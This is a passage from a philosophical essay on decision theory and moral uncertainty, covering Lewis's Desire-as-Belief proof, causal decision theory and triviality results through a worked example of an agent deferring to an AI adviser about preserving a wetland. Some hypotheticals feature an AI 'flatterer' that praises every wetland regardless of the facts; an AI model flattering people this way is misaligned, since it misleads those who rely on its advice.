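Here M₁, M₂ and so on are the moral theories, and d is how much the agent desires the option, all things considered, on the supposition that a theory is true. To use invented numbers, someone who cares about family as well as morality might desire the charitable gift to degree 60 and the family gift to degree 40 if the impartial theory is true, and to degrees 30 and 60 if the other is. Overall, they then desire the family gift more, by 52 to 42. The four numbers share a unit because they all measure one person's desires. The method also works for theories that don't assign numbers to options. Someone tempted to lie to a friend about the friend's terrible singing can suppose that lying is absolutely wrong, and then consider how much they would want to lie.

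This requires comparing desires across suppositions. Bradley called that a confusion in his 2017 book, arguing that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we easily make such comparisons with beliefs. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. Bradley has since clarified that we can compare desires in this way by calculating each conditional desirability and seeing which is greater. He objects only to using these comparisons as the starting point for deriving numerical desirabilities.

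In the wetland example, it doesn't matter whether d has a different zero under each theory, as it might if it is Bradley's conditional desirability. The two theories here are Å and ¬Å, and the AI's praise has raised C(Å) to 0.8. The tautology is worth 7.5 on the supposition of Å and 0.5 on that of ¬Å.

| Supposition | Credence | A, fixed scale | ¬A, fixed scale | A, Bradley's measure | ¬A, Bradley's measure |
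|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| ¬Å | 0.2 | −4 | 5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.2 | 5 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

Under each theory, we subtract the same amount from both options, so the lead is 2.2 either way. An AI could therefore advise a morally uncertain agent by providing evidence about which theory is true, and leave the desires to the agent.

This division of labour would protect the agent from extravagant claims. If an AI described a theory on which the wetland is worth a million, an agent with credence 0.01 in that theory would not have to add 10,000 to the value of preservation. It would ask how much it would want the wetland preserved if the theory were true, and might answer 12. The drawback is that morality influences the agent only as much as the agent allows. The developer, whose desire for preservation is 3 on either supposition, could become certain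 that preservation is good and still not want it. Makins accepts this because the proposal concerns instrumental rationality, which does not require any particular amount of moral concern.

Makins's formula weights the theories by unconditional credences, so it can differ from Jeffrey's V when an option is evidence about which theory is true. After the newspaper headline, the formula gives preservation a value of 4.4, while V(A) is 3. The formula doesn't have to equal V to serve as a rule for choosing. Someone deciding whether to preserve the wetland may reasonably doubt, as causal decision theorists do, that the evidence the decision provides should count for or against making it.

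## Causal decision theory and other objections to Lewis's proof

Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, and they usually argue for this with Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a second, opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right nine times in ten has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. On Jeffrey's theory, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, because taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Causal decision theorists reply that your choice can't change what is already in the box, so you get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever it contains.

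For Collins, the two theories disagree only about how to revise your beliefs when you suppose that you perform an act. Jeffrey's theory conditions on the act, while the causal theory supposes it counterfactually. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not in fact shoot Kennedy, someone else must have, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Let C(X if A) be the agent's credence in X on the counterfactual supposition that A were true, as opposed to C(X given A). The causal desirability of A is then

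U(A) = sum of V(w) × C(w if A) over all worlds w.

The worlds have the same values as before, and only the weights are different.

### Why the proof seems to fail

Lewis used U to assess choices and V to measure desires. There is something to be said for this division. Suppose, Williams suggests, that you wake up the next day having forgotten which boxes you took. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took just the opaque one. But in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek object to separating what is desirable from what is worth choosing. It does seem odd that you could want A, all things considered, have it entirely in your power to bring A about, and yet be rational to bring about the opposite. If U measures desire, Desire-as-Belief becomes

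U(A) = C(Å).

Lewis's simpler proof then loses its first step, Invariance. Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged because the weights in V(A) are already conditional on A. The weights in U(A) are not, so learning A can change U(A). Bradley and Stefánsson show this with Newcomb's problem. To add some numbers, if you are 50% confident that the million is there, taking both boxes has a causal value of $501,000. If learning that you will take both lowers your confidence to 10%, the causal value falls to $101,000.

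In the wetland example, whether the wetland survives has no effect on whether its survival is good, so C(Å if A) is C(Å). In the simple version, U(A) is therefore 1 × C(Å) + 0 × C(¬Å) = C(Å), as Desire-as-Belief requires. In the version with degrees of value, U(A) is 10 × C(Å) − 4 × C(¬Å). The next table, which is not from the literature, compares U(A) with V(A).

| What the agent has learned | C(Å) | V(A) | U(A) |
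|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| T | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| The newspaper headline ("A or T") | 0.6 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Praise from the council's flatterer ("A or Å") | 0.67 | 3 | 5.3 |
| The flatterer's praise, then A | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

Losing the wetland is still worth 5, so the flatterer's praise reverses the agent's preference on the causal measure but not on Jeffrey's. Both verdicts make sense. Suppose the agent could overrule the council. If the council has already decided to preserve the wetland, which has a 2/3 chance, preservation is worth 3 on average. If it has decided against, which has a 1/3 chance, the AI's praise shows that preservation would be good, and it is worth 10. Guaranteeing preservation is therefore worth (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 10, or about 5.3, so an agent that can guarantee it should do so. An agent that can only wait for the council's announcement should still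 hope to hear that the wetland will be lost, because news of its preservation would explain away the praise. These verdicts support Lewis's division between choice and desire more than they support Byrne and Hájek.

### How Williams rebuilds the proof

One favourable example can't establish Desire-as-Belief, and Williams argues that Lewis's proof returns once causal decision theorists define C(X if A).

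Start with an agent that satisfies U(A) = C(Å), and let its credences change to the ones it has on the counterfactual supposition of A. Supposing A a second time makes no further difference, so U(A) stays the same. If Desire-as-Belief holds both before and after the change, then

C(Å if A) = U_new(A) = U(A) = C(Å).

This is a causal counterpart of Independence. It leads to a contradiction only if something else determines C(Å if A).

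Suppose that an agent's credence in X if A were true is its estimate of the objective chance of X given A. An agent that knows all the chances will then satisfy the causal counterpart of Independence only if the chance of Å given A equals the chance of Å. Suppose also that A and Å are independent and each has a chance of 1/2. Conditioning this distribution on "A or Å" gives a second distribution, in which the chance of Å is 2/3 but its chance given A is still 1/2. An agent that knows these new chances violates Desire-as-Belief. Williams has to assume that the second distribution is possible, but it would be strange if rational desire required it to be impossible.

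Other causal decision theorists use dependency hypotheses, which describe how outcomes depend causally on the agent's act. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the rival hypotheses,

C(X if A) = C(K₁) × C(X given A ∧ K₁) + C(K₂) × C(X given A ∧ K₂) + …

An agent that is certain of one hypothesis gives it all the weight, so C(X if A) equals C(X given A). U then equals V, and Lewis's original proof applies when the agent learns "A or Å".

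A defender might reply that nobody could be certain of the dependency hypothesis and still be unsure whether A is good. That is true in the wetland example, where knowing what preservation would lead to means knowing whether it is worth 10 or −4, but the goodness of many acts depends on chance. Suppose that releasing a pair of rare birds would be good if they bred and bad if they did not, and that they would have an even chance of breeding. An agent can know all this and be only 50% confident that releasing them would be good, so Williams's argument applies.

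### Imaging and the devil's game

One formulation does block the proof. An agent *images* on A by moving its credence in each world to the most similar world where A is true. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, this gives

C(X if A) = C(if A were true, X would be true).

Let G be the proposition that the world is a good one, and let Å be the counterfactual "if A were true, G would be true". On the supposition of A, the agent's credence in Å is its credence that if A were true, then if A were true, G would be true. In Stalnaker's logic, this nested counterfactual is equivalent to Å, so C(Å if A) = C(Å) for every agent. Williams does not spell out the further step that gives the equation U(A) = C(Å). If worlds in G are worth 1 and all others 0, then U(A) = C(G if A) = C(Å), and this remains true whatever the agent learns.

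Campbell argued that C(Å) is really a conditional credence, and that Lewis was therefore wrong to let credences in A and Å vary separately. That proposal conflicts with Lewis's earlier result about conditionals. Imaging also allows something close to it, because the credence in a counterfactual can always equal an *imaged* credence. "A is good" can therefore be a disguised conditional for someone who measures desire by imaging, though Campbell, like Lewis, measured it by Jeffrey's rule.

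Williams rejects imaging because it can lead an agent to make terrible choices. Suppose nobody flips a certain fair coin. On the theories of counterfactuals that Lewis and Williams defend, it is true that if someone flipped it a billion times, it would not land heads every time, even though a billion heads has a minute chance. Now suppose the devil offers you a game. If a long series of flips comes up all heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. Suppose the chance of all heads is one in a million and hell is worth −10 million sweets. Weighted by chance, playing is worth about 2 − 10 = −8 sweets, so you should refuse. An agent that images on playing gives no weight to hell and expects two sweets, so it plays. John Hawthorne has described cases in which, on the same theories, an agent could be certain of a counterfactual whose conditional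 chance is only 1/3. It would then play even though it knew it would probably lose.

A defender could look for a better theory of counterfactuals. Williams answers that imaging will produce cases like this unless its credences match expected chances, and if they do match, the proof from chances applies. This is a serious problem for Byrne and Hájek in particular, because they turned to causal decision theory on the grounds that desirability should agree with what is worth choosing. They can hardly measure desirability with a theory that leads to bad choices.

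### Causal expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson show that U(A) = C(Å) would fail in any case, because a causal decision theorist will make the same judgements about Ann and Bob as anyone else. The remedy is again to allow many levels of goodness. Grouping the worlds in the formula for U by their values gives

U(A) = g₁ × C(G₁ if A) + g₂ × C(G₂ if A) + …

This is a causal version of Desire-as-Expectation. It holds whether C(X if A) comes from chances, dependency hypotheses or imaging, because the derivation only involves grouping worlds of equal value. Williams's argument does not apply to it, because this version does not equate U(A) with the credence in any single proposition.

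When the agent hears T and conditions on it, U(A) rises from 3 to 7.2. The rise comes from the fixed values of 10 and −4, which this thesis shares with Broome's, not from the causal weights. Those weights matter only when A is evidence about its own goodness, as it is after the headline or the flatterer's praise.

### Do beliefs about value change by conditioning?

Graham Oddie suggested that an ideal agent would be harmonious, meaning that it would desire things to the extent that it believed them good. If there are facts about value, its beliefs would also be true. If Lewis is right, such an agent cannot be both harmonious and rational. In 1994 Oddie challenged the premise that beliefs about value change by conditioning, and he later recommended causal decision theory as a way to avoid Lewis's result.

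His argument, which Piller sets out, applies easily to the wetland. Before hearing the AI, the agent calculates that preservation is worth 3, so it should be certain that preservation is good to degree 3. After hearing T, it should be certain that preservation is good to degree 7.2. Conditioning can't produce this change, because a proposition with a credence of 1 keeps that credence whatever the agent learns. Oddie concluded that beliefs about degrees of goodness concern "changing" propositions, such as "It is raining", which may be false on Monday and true on Tuesday.

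Piller agrees that something has changed, but doesn't think conditioning is at fault. Suppose a forecast raises your credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9. You were certain that your credence was 0.5 and are now certain that it is 0.9, even though you conditioned correctly. Your belief changed because the credence it is about changed. Piller thinks degrees of goodness behave in the same way because they are expectations. For example, on any plausible notion of value, a lottery ticket becomes more valuable once it is declared the winner.

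Piller's position is stronger here. The agent knew that the preserved wetland would turn out to be worth either 10 or −4, and 3 was only the average. Conditioning on T changes the agent's credences in those two outcomes, and so changes the average. Piller's solution therefore allows value deference, but it does so through a fixed scale of outcomes, and he acknowledges that it is close to Broome's. Oddie's account, on which the propositions change, would need some other rule for what the agent should believe after T.

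Piller objects more generally that Lewis's argument proves too much, since it would refute every theory of practical reason, even one on which we should aim only for what is good enough. But this exaggerates Lewis's result, which is only that V(A) can't always equal the unconditional credence in a fixed proposition. Egoists, for example, can still hold that we should desire a thing to the degree that we expect it to benefit us, a view with the same form as Broome's equation.

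Piller also rejects Price's equation, using the example of people who believe that whatever happens is good. If they are unsure whether A will occur, Price's equation makes both A and ¬A maximally desirable, which Piller considers inconsistent with their belief that the world contains only good things. But Price's answer seems right, because people who are sure that things will be good either way have no reason to hope for one outcome over the other.

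### Did Lewis refute the right thesis?

Other critics object to the view Lewis chose to refute, not to his algebra. According to Daskal's *Absolute value as belief* (2010), Ruth Weintraub argued in *Desire as belief, Lewis notwithstanding* (2007) that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's equation. The case of Ann and Bob suggests that she is right. But rejecting the equation does not settle how an agent's desires should respond to its beliefs about value.

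Daskal tries to fill this gap with a new decision-theoretic statement of anti-Humeanism, which he argues is immune to arguments like Lewis's. He concedes that it could face other decision-theoretic arguments. Immunity to Lewis's proof is also not enough for value deference, since the developer is immune too but ignores the AI. If each world's absolute value is fixed and the agent's desires follow it, conditioning on T will raise V(A) to 7.2, but Broome already provides that fixed scale.

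Byrne and Hájek offer the anti-Humean two further replies. One is that Lewis refuted the thesis only for hyper-idealised agents, and the other is that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism at all. The headline case counts against the first reply, because an agent only has to add up a few credences to see that 0.6 and 0.5 differ. The second reply does protect the view from Lewis, but it leaves an agent that has just heard T with no way to work out how much more to want the wetland preserved.

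## Proofs that target learning what is better

An agent could abandon every equation between desire and belief and still think that learning about value should change what it wants. Anyone who discovers that preserving the wetland is better than losing it should presumably start to prefer preservation. Russell and Hawthorne show that even this modest idea leads to absurd results when we state it as a general rule. They examine two versions:

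*Comparative Value.* When an agent learns that A is better than B, its V(A) becomes greater than its V(B).

*Exact Value.* When an agent learns that the value of A is x, its V(A) becomes x.

The first principle applies only while the agent still thinks that A and B could be true, and the second only while it still thinks that A could be true. Unlike Desire-as-Belief, neither principle puts credences and desirabilities on the same scale.

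The two principles also concern learning that something is true, which takes more than hearing an AI say it. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the AI's praise raises the wetland agent's V(A) to 7.2. A ratio of 99 would raise it to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−4) = 9.86, and only certainty would raise it to 10. The principles therefore describe how to respond to an adviser whose word is beyond doubt, which should be the easiest case.

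### Why two known facts cannot differ in value

Let S be the agent's present state, including its credences and values, and let S[A] be the state it reaches by updating on A. The proof against Comparative Value rests on two assumptions:

1. The order of updates does not matter: S[A][B] = S[B][A].
2. Repeating an update changes nothing: S[A][A] = S[A].

Conditioning obeys the principles Russell and Hawthorne call Commutativity and Idempotence. Discarding the worlds where A is false and then those where B is false leaves the same worlds as discarding them in the reverse order, and updating on A a second time discards nothing more.

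Now let K be the proposition that A is better than B, and suppose that an agent could learn A, B and K in turn without contradiction. Its final state is

S* = S[A][B][K].

V(A) in this state is how good the agent would expect things to be overall if it updated on A once more. So add that update:

S*[A] = S[A][B][K][A]

= S[A][A][B][K], by changing the order

= S[A][B][K], by dropping the repetition

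= S*.

The extra update has made no difference, so V(A) equals how good the agent already expects things to be. The same steps with B in place of A show that V(B) equals this too, so V(A) = V(B). But the agent has learned K, so Comparative Value requires V(A) to be greater than V(B). Therefore no reasonable agent can regard A, B and K as jointly possible.

Russell and Hawthorne sum up the idea as "no news is not good news". In their example, A is that you will receive a million dollars and B is that you will have a pleasant lunch. The million is better and you could have both, but Comparative Value implies that you could not.

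A version of the proof with only one proposition uses *Good News*, the principle that when an agent learns that A is good, V(A) should exceed V(⊤), the value of things as they stand. Replacing B with ⊤ in the proof implies that whatever is good is false. Desire-as-Belief has almost the reverse consequence, that whatever is not good must be true.

Moving the zero of desirability, as Bradley does, would not help. Once the agent knows A and B, both have a desirability of 0 on Bradley's measure, so they are still equal.

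Saying that "A is better than B" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false would not help either. Lewis suggested that someone who takes the parallel view about conditionals could refuse to join them to other sentences with "and", or could stop adding up their probabilities in the usual way. Russell and Hawthorne's proof survives both changes, because it never places K inside a longer sentence or adds any probabilities. It assumes only that an agent can update on K. Someone could deny that too, but would then have no use for a principle about what to want after learning K.

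### Ten dollars and twenty dollars

Exact Value fails in the same way. Suppose one box contains $10 and another contains $20, and you care only about money. Under Exact Value, you value getting the first box at 10 and getting the second at 20. Then you learn that you will get both. Updating again on getting either box changes nothing, so getting each one now has the value of your whole situation, 30. Since 30 is neither 10 nor 20, Exact Value implies that anyone who learns what is in the boxes can rule out getting both.

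Adding some probabilities, which are not in Russell and Hawthorne's paper, shows that the difficulty begins before you know what you will get.

| What you get | Credence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $20 box | 0.6 | 20 |
| Only the $10 box | 0.1 | 10 |
| Both boxes | 0.3 | 30 |

By Jeffrey's rule,

V(you get the $20 box) = (0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.9, or about 23.3

V(you get the $10 box) = (0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.4 = 25.

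You know that the $20 box is better, but hearing that you will get the $10 box would be better news, because it would be a strong sign that you are getting both.

When we call one box better, we usually mean that it makes a bigger difference. Adding the $20 box to the other takes you from $10 to $30, whereas adding the $10 box takes you only from $20 to $30. This is still true after you learn that you will get both, since losing the $20 box would cost you more. V does not isolate that difference, because it also reflects whatever else getting the box is evidence for.

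### Restricting the principle to open questions

A natural repair is to apply Comparative Value only to agents that have not yet learned A or B. The restriction would also have to cover suppositions, or the proof would still apply to an agent that merely supposed it was getting both boxes. Russell and Hawthorne prefer to think of an update as a supposition, because some truths can be supposed but not learned, such as that it is raining and you never learn that it is.

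Even with suppositions included, the restriction is too weak. In the table, you have not learned that you will get either box, yet V ranks them in the wrong order. Now suppose somebody has taped the boxes together, so that you will get both or neither. You still don't know whether you will get either one, but learning that you will get one would tell you that you will get the other, so V is 30 for each.

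The principle works much better when A and B exclude each other. The theorem shows that A, B and K cannot all be true, which is trivial for exclusive options. In the wetland example, let K be Å, on which preservation is worth 10 and losing the wetland is worth 5. Whatever else the agent learns, as long as both outcomes remain possible, learning Å gives it V(A) = 10 and V(¬A) = 5. Comparative Value therefore holds for this pair, and the agent updates only by conditioning. Good News also holds until the agent learns A. After the agent learns Å alone, V(⊤) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is below V(A) = 10. Once it also learns A, V(⊤) rises to 10.

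These theorems therefore don't affect advice about a choice between alternatives. They can affect advice that ranks two things the town might have together, such as the wetland and a clinic, because that ranking may not settle which announcement to hope for. An adviser can avoid the problem by comparing the wetland without the clinic to the clinic without the wetland. For the boxes, this means comparing 20 with 10, which gives the ranking we wanted.

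### Value on the hypothesis of value

Exact Value has a close relative in Lewis's own work. His Principal Principle is a rule for deferring to objective chances: given that the chance of A is x, your credence in A should be x. The counterpart for value, where Aᵢ is the proposition that A is good to degree i, is

V(A ∧ Aᵢ) = i.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* granted this equation for the sake of argument. According to *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018), several philosophers have relied on it implicitly in two other debates, one about choice under moral uncertainty and one about transformative choices, such as whether to become a parent, where people cannot know in advance what the outcome will be like for them. The paper accepts that the equation holds trivially in some contexts but argues that it fails in these two.

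Makins gives a reason to doubt it in the moral case. Defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness have in mind a morally conscientious person, whose preferences follow whichever moral theory is under consideration. But most people compromise between morality and their own interests. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman disagree about whether the resulting ranking is really the person's preference, but both think people do compromise this way. A farmer who would lose grazing land might therefore value preservation at 6 on the hypothesis that it is morally worth 10, without being irrational.

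If an agent's values follow goodness, as Broome's equation requires, whether the principle holds depends on what Aᵢ states. If Aᵢ states that the world is good to degree i, the principle follows, since every world at that level has value i. But Aᵢ may instead state how good a particular thing is, such as preserving the wetland or closing the clinic. Suppose both happen in one world, where preservation is good to degree 9 and the closure to degree 2. The principle would require an agent that learned everything about that world to value preservation at 9 and the closure at 2, while Broome's equation would require it to value both at the goodness of the world. These requirements conflict unless everything true in a world is good to the same degree. Price's equation led to the same conclusion with two levels of goodness, and this argument, which is not from the literature, extends it to any number.

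Doing without degrees of goodness does not by itself remove the difficulty, as *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (Nissan-Rozen 2011) and Comparative Value both show. Nissan-Rozen considers people who discover that their moral judgements are inconsistent, for example because they rank one act above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. He treats such people as uncertain which of their judgements are true. He concludes that a consistent account of their choices can use only degrees of belief in comparisons, such as "act *a* is morally superior to act *b*", and not degrees of moral value. But when he adds these beliefs to Savage's model of decision-making, he finds a triviality result there too.

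Nissan-Rozen later proved, in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, that three further conditions he considers reasonable are compatible with Broome's equation only in trivial cases. An agent that defers to an AI about value has to choose between giving up the equation and giving up one of the conditions.

It should keep the equation. The wetland agent satisfies it throughout, is uncertain about both facts and values, and prefers some outcomes to others, so its case is not trivial. It must therefore violate at least one of the three conditions. Yet it learns by conditioning and passes the tests of evidence, transfer and durability. A condition that rules out such an agent is too strong to be a requirement of rationality, however reasonable it looks by itself. The argument about the clinic should drop the assumption that an agent's desire for each thing must match that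 thing's own degree of goodness.

### Reports that carry a date

Even a principle of deference to chance has to limit the evidence it applies to. Russell and Hawthorne consider a principle they call Exact Probability, which resembles Lewis's principle about chance but has no such limit. Under Exact Probability, your credence in A, conditional on the probability of A being x, should be x whatever else you have learned. Suppose you have seen a coin land tails. Your credence in heads is 0, and learning that heads had a probability of 0.5 should not change that. Exact Probability would require a credence of 0.5, so it implies that a coin with any chance of landing heads cannot land tails.

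Lewis's principle avoids this because it applies only if your other evidence is admissible. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the outcome's chance. The coin's history before the toss is normally admissible, but seeing the result is not. Once you have seen the result, the chance of heads before the toss should no longer guide your belief, even though it was still 0.5.

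An agent can treat an AI's report about value in the same way. Let R be the proposition that on Monday the AI expected the world to be good to degree 7.2 if the wetland was preserved. R is an ordinary fact about Monday, and nothing that happens later can make it false. The agent's principle of deference is then

V(A ∧ R ∧ E) = 7.2, for any admissible evidence E.

Here E is admissible if it would not have changed the AI's estimate, perhaps because the AI already had it. If a survey on Tuesday finds that the wetland is badly polluted, the agent has evidence that the AI lacked. Suppose this evidence would have lowered the AI's credence in Å from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent should then go back to valuing preservation at 3, because the AI's report, though not mistaken, is out of date.

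This rule extends New Reflection, which Dorst and colleagues found too permissive, to any evidence the adviser lacks. That evidence can include the report itself, so the agent sometimes should not copy the reported number, as in the Rembrandt case. The agent also needs separate grounds for trusting the AI's estimates, such as Total Trust.

Dated reports also resolve the problem of the boxes. Suppose that on Monday an AI with the credences in the table reports 23.3 for the $20 box and 25 for the $10 box. On Tuesday you learn that you will get the $10 box. V for that box stays at 25, but V for the $20 box rises to 30, because getting it now means getting both. When you learn that you will get the $20 box too, both values are 30. These changes are compatible with the Monday reports. Russell and Hawthorne's proof requires the principle to apply after you have learned about both boxes, and by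 then you have inadmissible evidence.

Lewis might not have been entitled to this kind of exception. *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013) shows that Lewis's own Principal Principle can hold before an agent updates by Jeffrey's generalised rule and fail afterwards, and argues that his reason for rejecting Desire-as-Belief therefore counts against the Principal Principle too.

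For example (the numbers are not the paper's), suppose you think a coin is equally likely to have a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of landing heads, so your credence in heads is 0.5. After the toss you glimpse the coin in poor light, and your credence in heads rises to 0.9. Your credence that the chance was 0.8 and the coin landed heads rises from 0.4 to 0.72, while your credence that the chance was 0.8 and it landed tails falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Your credence in heads given that the chance was 0.8 is now 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97, instead of 0.8.

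Lewis could answer that the glimpse is inadmissible. That seems right, but a defender of Desire-as-Belief could then call the newspaper headline inadmissible, and say that V(A) has to equal C(Å) only for agents that have not seen it. An agent that has seen the headline would then need another rule for what to want, and Broome's equation already provides one that works both before and after the agent sees it. Dated deference has no such gap as long as the agent knows how the AI would respond to the new evidence. A useful adviser would therefore report both its estimate and how that estimate depends on facts that may soon come to light, such as the state of the water.

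### Updates whose order matters

Russell and Hawthorne think the only real option for anyone who wants to keep the original principles unrestricted is to deny that updates always commute. If an update only removes possibilities, the order cannot matter. In dynamic semantics, a rival theory of meaning, a sentence is more like an instruction for changing the listener's state, and the order of instructions often matters. They compare this to a recipe, where adding two eggs, stirring and baking gives a very different result from stirring, baking and then adding two eggs.

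They build a simple model in which ordinary factual sentences still remove possibilities but "A is better than B" works as a test:

S[A is better than B] = S, if V(A) is greater than V(B) in S,

and otherwise the absurd state, in which the agent has ruled out everything.

Comparative Value holds in this model because only agents that already value A above B pass the test. The model blocks the earlier proof because updates no longer commute, so the order in which an agent learns two things can determine whether it ends up in the absurd state. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, worth 5, 10 and 15. A is true only in the world worth 10, and B is true in the other two. V(A) and V(B) are both 10, so an agent told that A is better ends up in the absurd state. But if the agent first learns that the world worth 15 is not actual, V(B) falls to 5, and the agent passes the test when told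 that A is better.

Repeating a sentence can also change whether an agent accepts it. Their model treats "it might be raining" as a similar test, which an agent passes if it has not ruled out rain. An undecided agent can therefore accept "it might be raining, and it isn't" once, since it applies the test before ruling out rain. If it hears the sentence again, it fails the test because it has already ruled out rain.

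The model has a serious defect when applied to deference. When an agent hears that A is better than B, either all its credences and values stay the same or it is left with no coherent state. So no agent can go from preferring B to preferring A by accepting that A is better.

| Agent | V(A) | V(¬A) | Result of "preserving the wetland is better than losing it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland agent, before the AI speaks | 3 | 5 | Absurd state |
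| Wetland agent, after conditioning on T | 7.2 | 5 | No change |
| Developer, after conditioning on T | 3 | 5 | Absurd state |

The wetland agent passes the test only after conditioning on the ordinary fact that the AI praised preservation. By then it already prefers preservation, so the test makes no further difference.

Russell and Hawthorne do not claim that the model is realistic, and hearers might learn something from evaluative sentences in a richer one. We could follow their model of conditionals, in which "If A, then B" is only a test for a hearer that already accepts or rejects B on the supposition of A, while any other hearer learns from it that A is not true without B. "Preservation is good" would then be a test for agents that are certain about Å, and all other agents would discard the worlds where Å is false. This is the same as conditioning on Å, which also changes nothing for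 an agent certain of Å and leaves no worlds for an agent certain of ¬Å. Agents can now learn from the sentence, but only because it expresses a fixed proposition, and its updates commute again.

There may be a different reason to reject conditioning as the rule for moral learning. In *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, Weatherson (2018) represents each world as a description of the facts paired with that world's value, 1 or 0. If only one proposition is in question, there are four worlds, each with a credence of 1/4. Suppose an argument then convinces someone that it would be good if the proposition were true. This rules out the world where the proposition is true and the value is 0. Conditioning raises the other three credences to 1/3, so the person's credence in the proposition falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But an argument that preserving the wetland would be good should not, by itself,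 make anyone more doubtful that the council will preserve it.

One response Weatherson considers is that people do not learn moral propositions by conditioning. Another is to have each world assign a value to every possible description of the facts, including descriptions that are false there. The wetland example in effect does this, because Å is true or false even in worlds where the wetland is lost. Learning Å removes half of the preserved worlds and half of the lost ones, so C(A) stays at 0.5.

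Weatherson sees a drawback in the second response, which is that it distinguishes states of mind that make no difference to how anyone is disposed to behave. For example, the two kinds of world where the wetland is lost are both worth 5. But the AI is more likely to praise preservation in one kind of world than in the other, so an agent's credences about goodness affect how it would bet on what the AI will say, even after the bulldozers have arrived.

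## Changes of value that conditioning cannot represent

Each time the wetland agent has changed its mind so far, the cause has been a change in its beliefs. Collins, following Jeffrey, calls this a *doxastic* change in expected value. He distinguishes it from a *valuational* change, in which the agent comes to value the worlds themselves differently. A formula that evidential and causal decision theorists can both accept shows where each occurs:

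desirability of A = sum of v(w) × C_A(w) over all worlds w where A is true.

Here v(w) is the agent's value for world w, and C_A is its credence function after it revises its beliefs to accommodate A. Conditioning and imaging revise credences differently, but neither changes v.

It takes one line to show that conditioning never reorders fully specified worlds. If evidence E is true in world w, then

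V_new(w) = V(w ∧ E) = V(w),

because w already includes E. If two worlds are both compatible with the evidence, whichever was better before is still better afterwards. Moving the zero of the scale does not change the order either.

"The wetland is preserved" covers worlds worth 10 and worlds worth −4, so the AI's praise can make the agent want preservation more by shifting credence towards the better ones. "The wetland is preserved, and preserving it is good" covers only worlds worth 10, so the praise cannot change its value. Because conditioning changes credences but not the ranking of worlds, evidence about goodness never changes the preference of the developer, who ranks every world without the wetland above every world with it. Desire by Necessity gives all rational agents the same ranking of worlds, so under it the developer would be irrational, but conditioning still could not correct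 the mistake.

### An engineer, a trustee and a neighbour

Suppose the AI tells an engineer that the wetland has value of its own, apart from anything it does for people or animals. Call this hypothesis H. For the engineer, preservation would be worth 10 if H were true and is otherwise worth −4. But the engineer gives H no credence at all, so V(A) is −4. After the AI speaks,

C(H given T) = C(H ∧ T) / C(T) = 0,

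and V(A) is still −4. The AI's reliability is irrelevant, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

By contrast, someone who gave H even a very small credence, such as 0.001, would need a combined ratio of about 1,800 to prefer preservation to losing the wetland. Six independent AIs, each with a ratio of 4, would provide more than that (4⁶ is 4,096), whereas even a million such AIs could not change the engineer's preference.

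People can also lack credence in a hypothesis because they have never thought of it. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) give this as one objection to treating every change of preference as Bayesian learning, which requires agents to have already assigned some probability to every relevant outcome. An agent can partly protect itself by reserving some credence for "preservation is good for a reason I haven't thought of". The AI's verdict can then raise that credence, even if the agent would have dismissed the AI's actual reason.

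A trustee who manages land for a charity does not think of goodness as a feature of worlds, so there is no proposition Å for the AI's statement to support. But the trustee wants to do whatever a trusted adviser approves of, so preserving the wetland is worth 10 if the AI approves and −4 if it does not. If the trustee initially thinks approval and disapproval equally likely, V(A) starts at 3. Once the AI approves, V(A) rises to 10. This is higher than the wetland agent's 7.2 because the trustee does not also consider whether the AI is right.

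This is ordinary conditioning, but it fails the transfer test because the trustee values the approval itself. A trustee who was going to preserve the wetland anyway would sacrifice up to 14 units of value to have someone reprogram the AI to approve. The wetland agent would sacrifice nothing for this, because approval that someone had arranged would not be evidence.

The trustee could care only about approval that the AI would give after studying the facts and would have withheld had the facts been different. Whether the AI would approve on those terms is a fact, so the trustee can be uncertain about it, treat the AI's statement as evidence, and change course after discovering that the AI was flattering. This comes very close to value deference without any belief about goodness, but the trustee still cannot wonder whether such well-informed approval might be mistaken.

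A neighbour has the wetland agent's original credences and values but also knows that this AI praises every wetland, so the praise is no evidence and C(Å) stays at 0.5. But the AI describes dawn over the reeds so beautifully that the neighbour comes to value a preserved wetland at 6, instead of −4, in the case where preserving it is not good. The description contains no facts new to the neighbour. V(A) is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the neighbour prefers preservation.

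| Hearer | V(A) before the AI speaks | V(A) afterwards | V(A) knowing that the AI praises every wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland agent | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Engineer | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Trustee, before refining the desire | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Neighbour | 3 | 8 | 8 |

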